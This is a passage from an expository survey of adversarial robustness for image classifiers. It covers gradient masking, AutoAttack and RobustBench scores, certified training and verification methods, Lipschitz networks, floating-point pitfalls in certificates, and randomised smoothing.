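They warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat a clean result on all five checks as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this practice in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, which studies defences that inject random noise into the network. A network can pass all five checks even when most of its apparent robustness comes from masking.

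### Why adversarial training largely held up

The two defences that survived the 2018 re-examination were both forms of adversarial training. One, a variant that reuses adversarial examples from an earlier model, had a claimed accuracy of only about 15% on CIFAR-10 at half the usual radius, where PGD training keeps over 70%. The other was PGD training, whose accuracy Athalye and colleagues could not reduce below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. They noted that the original evaluation had already included all five checks.

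PGD training adds nothing that blocks the gradient, and attacks on the trained network succeed on about half the images, so its gradients clearly carry information. A network could in principle still lower its training loss if its gradients led PGD to weak adversarial examples, as happened with FGSM in FGSM-trained networks. That is probably much harder when the search takes many steps from a new random start each time, because the gradients would have to be misleading throughout the search.

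Later results support this. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% for their wide CIFAR-10 network in 2017, and after years of new attacks, their entry on the public leaderboard RobustBench now stands at 44.04%. In the attack contest that the same team ran for its CIFAR-10 network, the best attack beat the second best by only 0.03 points when Croce and colleagues checked in 2021. They caution, though, that researchers had tested attacks so often on the same few networks that some attacks may have become specialised to them. Gradient-free attacks, however, overturned the ℓ2 result for the MNIST network.

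### AutoAttack

An adaptive attack takes skill and time, and two teams that each design their own can't compare results. AutoAttack gives up the tailoring in exchange for a test that is the same for everyone. Its four attacks run in order, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to change:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.
2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio, which keeps its gradient when cross-entropy goes flat.
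3. A targeted form of FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label instead of the highest loss within a fixed radius.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's outputs and no gradients.

The last one is there mainly as insurance against masking. If gradients are useless, the first three attacks suffer together.

Nobody has to choose a step size or any other setting. This matters because a badly chosen setting makes a network look more robust than it is, and the person running the test often invented the defence.

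A small demonstration in the software documentation by Croce and colleagues shows how combining attacks lowers measured accuracy. A network correctly classified 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images. A standard PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 58%. APGD with cross-entropy fooled it on 19 of the 46, leaving 27 correct (54%), and APGD with the other loss fooled it on one more, leaving 52%. On the full test set with all four attacks, the same network scores 59.53%. The 50 images happened to be harder than average, which shows why small test sets are unreliable.

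### RobustBench and its rules

RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers run the test themselves, independently of the inventors, and an entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network. (They accept self-reported scores temporarily and mark them as unverified.) They also admit only classifiers that meet three conditions:

- the gradient with respect to the input is not zero in general;
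- the same input always gives the same output;
- the network does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image.

These conditions exclude the designs on which standard attacks most often fail for reasons other than robustness. They also exclude designs that might be robust, including the random mixtures of classifiers discussed earlier. Croce and colleagues accept that this can bias the leaderboard, and say they will relax the rules if someone finds a reliable standard test for such models. The definition of robust accuracy would also have to change for randomised classifiers.

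AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even when a model meets the conditions. One network with an unusual activation function had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, but Square Attack contributed more than ten points of that drop, which is the second warning sign on the list above. Croce and colleagues ran Square Attack again with 30 restarts and got 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The board has a separate column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other attack.

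### Where the scores stand

The table gives the highest best-known robust accuracy, as a percentage, in four settings. The figures for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and for CIFAR-100 come from copies of the RobustBench leaderboard. The other two come from the list of downloadable networks that Croce and colleagues publish with their software. This list omits a few of the leaderboard's entries.

| Dataset and perturbation set | Clean | Robust | Date of copy |
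|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 2 April 2026 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54 | 84.97 | 22 May 2026 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22 | 42.66 | 3 April 2026 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.62 | 59.68 | 22 May 2026 |

The first row lists a very large network from Bartoldson and colleagues, trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. It scores almost 30 points higher than the entry from Mądry and colleagues. Under the same test, four methods published in 2019 and 2020 score less than 1.5%, and one of them scores zero, the same as a network with no defence.

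No CIFAR-10 entry on the leaderboard is dated after 2024, and better results exist elsewhere. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ with 95.76% clean accuracy, 86.06% under ℓ2, and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. The paper describes the ℓ∞ result on CIFAR-10 as a gain of 3.9 points over an older leader, but the gain over the current leader is 1.3 points. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims to beat the earlier ℓ∞ record by 11.4%, using a giant network and web-scale data, which would be a far larger advance than any on the leaderboard. Both teams used AutoAttack, so their figures are roughly comparable with the leaderboard's, but they tested their own models.

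### MeanSparse and the limits of a fixed test

MeanSparse is an add-on for adversarially trained networks. It alters their activation functions to remove small deviations of internal features from their averages. The MeanSparse paper argues that recognition barely depends on these deviations, while attacks depend on them heavily.

Under AutoAttack the add-on seemed to set new records. The organisers of RobustBench also list results from a version of APGD adapted to it, and the same happened on the RobustBench board for CIFAR-100:

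| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, leading network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, an earlier leader | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, leading network | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

In each case the apparent gain turned into a small loss. Removing small deviations makes the network's response flat in places, so masked gradients are the natural explanation, although the network passes all three admission rules. The results remove the reason for thinking that MeanSparse helps, but they don't prove that it makes a network less robust, because 73.71 and 73.10 are both upper bounds and the true values could be in either order.

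### What a score supports

The 73.71% was measured on 10,000 particular images. For new images from the same source, under the same attacks, ordinary sampling error is about 0.9 points either way, so the order of closely ranked entries means little. The two leading ImageNet networks differ by 0.12 points, which is six images if the organisers used the 5,000 given in their sample command. Robust accuracy also varies between classes, and Croce and colleagues found that under ℓ∞ attacks it was much worse for deer than for most other classes. Bartoldson and colleagues found that part of the shortfall from 100% comes from invalid images.

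Leaderboard scores can mislead someone choosing a network for other kinds of images. In an example by Croce and colleagues with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does help on this dataset when results are averaged over many kinds of corruption.

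An untested attack might lower the AutoAttack score of some networks much more than others. An extra targeted attack lowered the scores of eleven fairly conventional adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench by between 0.01 and 0.13 points. Other attacks lowered the scores of four entries with unusual components, including both MeanSparse networks, by between 2.2 and 11.1 points. A user can therefore trust the score of a conventional network much more than that of one with an unusual component. Even for the conventional networks the evidence is indirect, because the extra attack resembles those in AutoAttack and could miss the same weaknesses.

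The 73.71% upper limit on true robust accuracy at 8/255 also holds at 12/255, because every change allowed at 8/255 is allowed there too. It also holds for any ℓ2 radius above 1.74, because that ball contains the whole ℓ∞ ball. At smaller ℓ∞ radii, true robust accuracy is at least as high as at 8/255, but nobody knows how low it is at 8/255, so this gives no guaranteed minimum. The ℓ2 ball with the customary radius of 0.5 neither contains the ℓ∞ ball nor fits inside it, so the ℓ∞ score gives no bound on robust accuracy there.

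One five-layer network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a proven lower bound on its robust accuracy, which the other entries lack. Its accuracy is 44.73% on clean images and 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its developers proved that it classifies 32.24% of the images correctly under every change of up to 8/255. Its true robust accuracy therefore lies between 32.24% and 32.64%, so on this network AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for at most 0.4% of the test set. The leading network scores more than twice as high under AutoAttack, but its true robust accuracy has no known lower bound above zero.

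## Certified robustness from bounds on the network's outputs

The developers of the five-layer CIFAR-10 network did not need an attack to establish its 32.24%. They used a verifier, a program that computes a value the network's margin can't fall below anywhere in S. For an image with true label y, the margin over a wrong class j is

$$m_j(x+\delta)=z_y(x+\delta)-z_j(x+\delta)$$

where z_j is the logit of class j. The network answers correctly as long as every margin is positive. The lowest margin that an attack finds is at or above the true minimum, and a verifier's bound is at or below it. If the bounds are positive for all the wrong classes, no change in S alters the answer.

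A verifier is sound if it certifies only inputs for which no perturbation in S changes the network's prediction, and complete if it certifies all such inputs. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the faster methods are sound but incomplete.

### Intervals, layer by layer

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every unit. An ℓ∞ ball gives each input value xᵢ the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, and the intervals then pass through the network:

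1. At a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, write the incoming intervals as midpoints c and half-widths r. The new midpoints are Wc + b and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
2. At a ReLU, apply the function to both ends of each interval. This is exact for a single unit, because a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises.
3. Repeat up to the last layer, and subtract the logits there to get the margins.

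The computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network. As an example, take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and a single margin:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad m=h_1-h_2+0.1$$

At x = (0.6, 0.4) the margin is 0.2 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the answer is right. With ε = 0.1 the intervals are:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
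| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | 0.4 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| h₁ | 0 | 0.4 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0.2 |
| m | −0.1 | 0.5 |

The lower bound on m is negative, so IBP gives no certificate. But the true minimum of m is 0.1, so the network is robust at this radius. IBP combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, but no single input produces both, because h₁ is 0 only when x₁ is 0.5 and h₂ reaches 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.7.

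Interval bounds are exact when each input enters the computation once. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods for provable robustness, gives the example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. IBP computes the exact range of y, which is 0 to 2. In an image classifier, however, each pixel affects many units, and the error of the interval bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers.

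### Linear bounds

CROWN, a widely used alternative, keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries these lines through the later layers. It first needs an interval [l, u] for the ReLU's input a. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU is already linear over the whole interval. If the interval contains numbers of both signs, the unit is unstable, and the upper line joins the two ends of its graph:

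$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a)\ \le\ \frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}$$

The lower line can be αa for any α between 0 and 1. The tightest convex region around the graph is a triangle, bounded above by the upper line and below by the lines 0 and a. Zhao explains that a positive margin over such a region proves robustness because the region contains every value the unit can take, and linear layers preserve that containment.

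In the example, the input of h₁ is never negative, so h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ exactly. The second unit is unstable, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so h₂ is at most 0.5(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1. Substituting this into the margin gives

$$m\ \ge\ 0.5\,x_1-1.5\,x_2+0.5$$

The right-hand side is linear, so the formula for linear classifiers gives its minimum. Its value at the original input is 0.2, and the worst change lowers it by 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.2. The bound is therefore 0, which is better than −0.1, but a certificate requires a positive bound. The true margin stays positive at every radius below 0.15. Linear bounds can prove this for radii below 0.1, and interval bounds only for radii below 0.075.

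### Exact verification

A complete verifier removes the remaining error by treating the two states of each unstable ReLU separately. One way to do this is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable z that is either 0 or 1:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge a,\qquad h\le u\,z,\qquad h\le a-l\,(1-z)$$

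Setting z = 0 forces h to be 0, and z = 1 forces h to equal a. The solver then minimises the margin over the input and all the z variables together. If z could be any number between 0 and 1, these constraints would describe the triangle again. Some verifiers reduce the number of z variables by first running a fast, sound method to find the stable units, which need no z, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) describe in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

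Branch and bound starts with bounds that are quick to compute and splits the problem into cases only where those bounds fail to prove robustness. In the example, one split is enough. If x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0, then h₂ is 0 and the margin is x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. Otherwise the margin is 1.1 − 2x₂, which is also at least 0.1 because x₂ is at most 0.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the verifier certifies the input. On a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting until every case has a positive lower bound on the margin, it finds an adversarial example, or time runs out.

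Verifiers usually run out of time on adversarially trained networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained seven-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD and allowed the verifier up to 600 seconds per image. At a radius of 2/255, the network kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, the network kept 41.62%, and the verifier certified none. The networks have many unstable ReLUs, each of which can double the number of cases the verifier must check, so the low certified rates are not evidence that the networks are vulnerable.

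### Training on the bound

Certified training changes the network so that the proof becomes easier. It keeps the min-max objective but replaces the inner maximum with an upper bound. Cross-entropy depends only on the margins and falls as any of them rises, so a lower bound m̲ⱼ on each margin gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ \log\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big)$$

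The bounds are functions of the weights, so gradient descent can lower the right-hand side directly. If the small example is treated as a two-class problem, the loss is 0.554 on the original input and 0.644 in the true worst case. The linear bound gives 0.693 and the interval bound 0.744. The true worst-case loss is the highest value that adversarial training can compute for this example and the lowest that a sound bound can give.

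According to Mao and colleagues, the interval is still the most effective approximation for training, even though it is the least precise. They cite research that attributes this to the discontinuous and overly sensitive loss surfaces of tighter methods. CROWN shows how a discontinuity can arise. Its usual rule gives the lower line a slope of 1 if u is greater than −l and a slope of 0 otherwise. Suppose l is −0.2 and a weight update moves u from just below 0.2 to just above it. The lower bound on the unit's output then jumps from 0 to −0.2. The ends of an interval change continuously with the weights, so they guide gradient descent better.

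Training also makes the intervals tighter. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of the units in an IBP-trained network are unstable. Branch and bound therefore has few cases to split. But IBP training strongly restricts the weights, because the network's computations can't rely on large values cancelling, as they do in the example. It also switches off many units to make the bounds more precise.

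The benchmark only partly supports the advantage of loose bounds. CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the hidden layers and linear bounds for the final output, certified 1.1 points more than plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 but 2.7 points fewer at 8/255.

### Combining bounds with attacks

PGD underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, so several recent methods aim for a value in between.

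SABR applies intervals to only a small part of the perturbation set. It runs a PGD attack and places a small box of radius λε around the result, moving it inwards if necessary to keep it inside S. IBP then computes the loss over this box. Suppose the attack on the small example ends at (0.6, 0.5) and λ is 0.4. The box runs from 0.56 to 0.64 in x₁ and from 0.42 to 0.50 in x₂. The interval bound on the margin is 0.02 over this box, compared with −0.1 over the whole ball.

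TAPS passes intervals through the network's earlier layers, then runs PGD on the later layers within the resulting box of intermediate values. Interval propagation overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box instead of the whole ball.

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}}=(1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}}+\tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

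The weight τ controls the trade-off between accuracy and ease of proof. Mao and colleagues tuned it on CIFAR-10, trying values from 0.01 to 0.05 at radius 2/255 and from 0.4 to 0.6 at 8/255. A small amount of IBP is enough at the smaller radius, but IBP makes up about half the loss at the larger one.

None of these combined losses is a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not certify that the network is robust. Certification happens after training, when branch and bound checks the network.

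Two methods from 2026 add knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network of the same design, accurate but almost impossible to certify. De Palma's CC-Dist works on features, the values that enter a network's last layer. It pulls a mixture of the student's attacked features and interval bounds towards the teacher's features on the clean image. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) presents AD-CERT, which trains the student to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. AD-CERT adds the interval loss as a separate term.

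### Results on CIFAR-10

Earlier comparisons often used different verifiers and poorly tuned baselines, so Mao and colleagues tuned all the older methods and retrained them on one seven-layer network. They also corrected errors in how existing code handled batch normalisation. The table gives their results, De Palma's averages over six runs of CC-Dist, and the results of Melis and colleagues for AD-CERT. All figures are percentages under ℓ∞ changes, and "attacked" means empirical robust accuracy.

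| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attacked, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.77 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 49.96 | 35.25 | 35.69 |
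| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 66.09 | 51.49 | 35.11 | 35.54 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 | 64.43 | 70.62 | 55.18 | 35.05 | 36.40 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 68.39 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 |

The "about 0" for PGD means the verifier certified none of the first ten images when given 1,000 seconds per image. Small differences between the papers' results mean little because the papers used different verifiers and attacks.

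At 2/255, MTL-IBP, which combines attacks with intervals, gained 8.4 points of certified accuracy and 11.3 points of clean accuracy over IBP. At 8/255, nearly all the progress has been in clean accuracy, and the best certified accuracy in the table is only 0.56 points above IBP's. Most of the apparent progress at 8/255 disappeared once Mao and colleagues tuned IBP properly.

Distillation has mainly helped clean accuracy too. De Palma compared CC-Dist with the same method without a teacher. At 2/255 the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255 certified accuracy rose by only 0.16 points, well within the variation between runs. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own set-up, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was only 59.80%. They say the main remaining difference was the teacher, but concede that more tuning might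 close part of the gap. It's therefore still unclear which kind of distillation is better.

The certified networks also tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six methods on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, where each certifies about 94% of the 10,000 test images. All six failed to certify the same 452 images. If their failures were independent, they would have had almost no such images in common. Some images therefore seem to be hard for all current methods.

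Comparing networks of the same design shows how much accuracy is lost in exchange for provable robustness. At 2/255, De Palma's student scored 70.71% under AutoAttack against the teacher's 73.26%, and its clean accuracy was nearly seven points lower. The student's certified accuracy was about 64%. At 8/255, the student scored 36.80% under AutoAttack against the teacher's 41.62%, and its clean accuracy was 23 points lower. Mao and colleagues report that SABR slightly outperforms PGD training under attack at 8/255, by 36.11% to 35.93%, but their PGD baseline was weak compared with De Palma's PGD-trained teacher.

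The difference from the leaderboard is much larger. The leading network there scores 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, about twice the certified accuracy of AD-CERT. Requiring a proof can't account for most of this difference, because the PGD-trained teacher, which is smaller than the leading network and was trained without its extra data, also scores only 41.62%. The table doesn't show whether certified training would gain as much from the same resources.

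### Lipschitz networks

SortNet, which has a different architecture, has a higher certified accuracy at 8/255 than any network in the table. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, its certified accuracy is 40.39%, with 54.84% clean accuracy. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is only 56.94%. SortNet limits how quickly its outputs can change with its input, so certification needs no search over ReLU states.

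A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the size of the change to its input. If a margin has Lipschitz constant K and a positive value m(x) at the input x, it stays positive for every change smaller than m(x)/K. The verifier can compute K in advance, so for each input it needs only the margins from one ordinary forward pass. With several classes, the certified radius is the smallest value of m(x)/K across the margins.

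Under the ℓ2 norm, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid K for the whole network. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's is 1. In the small example, both linear layers have spectral norm √2, so K is 2 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.3/2 = 0.15. This is exactly the distance to the point (0.6, 0.55), where the margin reaches zero. The radius is exact partly because the first layer stretches all directions equally. In an ordinary deep network, the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, so the product can be far too large and the certified radius tiny.

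Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. An ordinary gradient step would make the matrices no longer orthogonal. Earlier designs rebuilt an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted parameters during training, which took a lot of computation. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies the current matrix by a small rotation at each step. It approximates the rotation with a few matrix products, and once per pass through the data it replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

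Image networks also have to combine information from neighbouring pixels, usually with convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its filter has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Their network therefore shifts some of its channels horizontally or vertically and uses the orthogonal matrices for the mixing.

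This design works at sizes that branch and bound can't handle. On CIFAR-10, a network with 512 million parameters, trained with extra synthetic images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained networks with two billion parameters:

| ImageNet network | ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified |
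|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| BRONet, 86 million, synthetic data | 36/255 | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| BRONet, 86 million | 36/255 | 49.3 | 37.6 |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| LiResNet, 51 million | 1 | 18.8 | 14.2 |

At radius 1, LipNeXt more than doubles the clean accuracy of the older network. At 36/255, Hu and colleagues claim a 3% improvement, which holds against BRONet without synthetic data. With synthetic data, BRONet is only half a point behind LipNeXt and has less than a twentieth of the parameters.

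These ℓ2 results can be compared with the earlier ℓ∞ results indirectly, through the weaker ℓ∞ guarantee they imply. An ℓ∞ change of size r to the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of at most 55.4r, so a proof for an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.95/255. At almost the same ℓ∞ radius, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 9 points lower than AD-CERT's and its clean accuracy is 13 points higher, though it uses a much larger network and more data. Certified accuracy is also still far below empirical robust accuracy in ℓ2. The best network on the CIFAR-10 list keeps 84.97% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at 0.42.

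### What the proof does not cover

A certificate applies to one input, so a certified accuracy of 65% on the test images is only an estimate of the certified accuracy on new ones. The network's owner can also run the verifier on each new image the network receives. If the verifier certifies that image at radius ε, the network gives the same answer on every image within ε of it, including the original if an opponent altered it by no more than ε. But the true label of a new image is unknown, so the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct.

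Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a check that needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. The guarantee limits how often, on average over future inputs, the check accepts an answer that an attacker has flipped, and it doesn't cover any particular input.

The choice of S limits these proofs as much as it limits attacks. Interval methods suit ℓ∞ balls, which are already boxes. Mao and colleagues point out that the smallest box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 1 lets every pixel take any value, so interval bounds are not useful for that ball. They also tested certified MNIST networks on 15 corruptions outside the set S used in training, such as blur and added stripes. Certified training helped a lot with some corruptions and did serious harm with others, including changes in brightness.

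Most proofs also describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed how to search for inputs on which rounding makes a complete verifier's claim false. Szász and colleagues built networks designed to change their answers depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

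In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether rounding errors can make Lipschitz certificates false. On three ordinarily trained networks, the false certificates he found had ℓ2 radii of about 0.000002 or less. He found none when he searched around test images at the standard radii. He then changed the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the verifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the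 total.

Murray's own verifier bounds the rounding error over the whole ball and requires the margin to exceed that bound as well. It rejected every certificate that his searches had refuted, and on most of the networks it certified almost as many images as before. Rounding appears to pose a negligible danger at ordinary radii for networks that their owners trained themselves, but anyone who relies on a certificate for weights from an untrusted source needs such a check.

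## Certified robustness from random noise

Verifiers that bound a network's outputs must track the perturbation through every layer, which restricts them to small or specially designed networks. Randomised smoothing only needs the network's predictions. It takes any classifier, called the base classifier, runs it on many noisy copies of the input, and returns the most common prediction. The proof applies to this vote, so the size of the base classifier is limited only by the compute available to run it.

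If f is the base classifier, the smoothed classifier g is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each pixel value. Good average performance under noise doesn't make f itself robust, but in the vote, the points near x where f is wrong are only a few lost votes. If an opponent moves x slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote shares can change only a little. The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 norm of about 28, while the certified radii are below 2.

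### The radius and its proof

Suppose f returns class A on a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns A for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The theorem assumes nothing about f and still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. Since p_B is at most 1 − p_A, a simpler valid radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A at least 0.9, this radius is at least 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

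The proof looks for the base classifier that would be worst for the defender. Fix a change δ. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two Gaussian clouds, and all we know about f is that it returns A on at least a share p_A of the first cloud. The worst f returns A on as little of the second cloud as possible. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on telling two distributions apart, gives the way to do this: f should return A at the points that are most likely under the first cloud relative to the second. For two Gaussians that differ only in their centres, this ratio depends only on the position along δ, so the worst f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. On the second cloud it returns A with probability

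$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

By the same argument, the runner-up's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). Class A keeps its lead as long as its lower bound exceeds this upper bound, that is, when ‖δ‖₂ is below R. In the example, a change of length 0.5 can lower A's share from 0.9 to 0.61 at worst, and a change of length 0.64 can lower it to one half.

For a linear base classifier with two classes, smoothing changes no answers and the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. The three-weight classifier has a score of 0.8 and a weight vector of length 2.29, so its boundary is 0.349 away. With σ = 0.5, it classifies 75.7% of noisy copies correctly, which gives the same radius, 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.757) = 0.349. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, in general, no larger radius can be certified from f's vote shares alone, because for any change δ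 longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but a different winner at x + δ.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
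3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh copies because the class may have come first partly by luck, in which case the same copies would overestimate its share. If 95,000 of the 100,000 copies are assigned to that class and σ is 0.5, the bound on p_A is about 0.948 and the radius is 0.81, slightly below the 0.82 that an exact share of 0.95 would give. Replacing p_B with 1 − p_A can reduce the radius much more. For the same σ, if p_A is 0.6 and p_B is 0.1, the full formula gives 0.38 and the simplified one gives 0.13.

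For each image, the guarantee has a 0.001 probability of failing because of an unlucky set of noise draws, however the opponent attacks. On a test set of 10,000 images, this means an average of at most ten false certificates, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 copies this is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The maximum is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and about 4.3σ with a million.

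Predicting a class without certifying a radius can be done with far fewer copies, abstaining if the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, this procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An opponent can cause an abstention with a change slightly smaller than R, which can leave the correct class so narrowly ahead that the sampled vote is too close, even though g is still right.

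### Why it suits ℓ2 and not ℓ∞

Gaussian smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball. To cover an ℓ∞ ball of radius r in d dimensions, the ℓ2 ball needs a radius of r√d, the distance to the corners. For the usual 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, that radius is 1.74. The correct class would need 99.97% of the votes at σ = 0.5, or 96% at σ = 1, where the images are almost all noise. The optimality theorem shows that no analysis based only on these votes can certify a corner beyond the radius R, because for every such corner there is a base classifier that fits the votes but whose smoothed prediction changes there.

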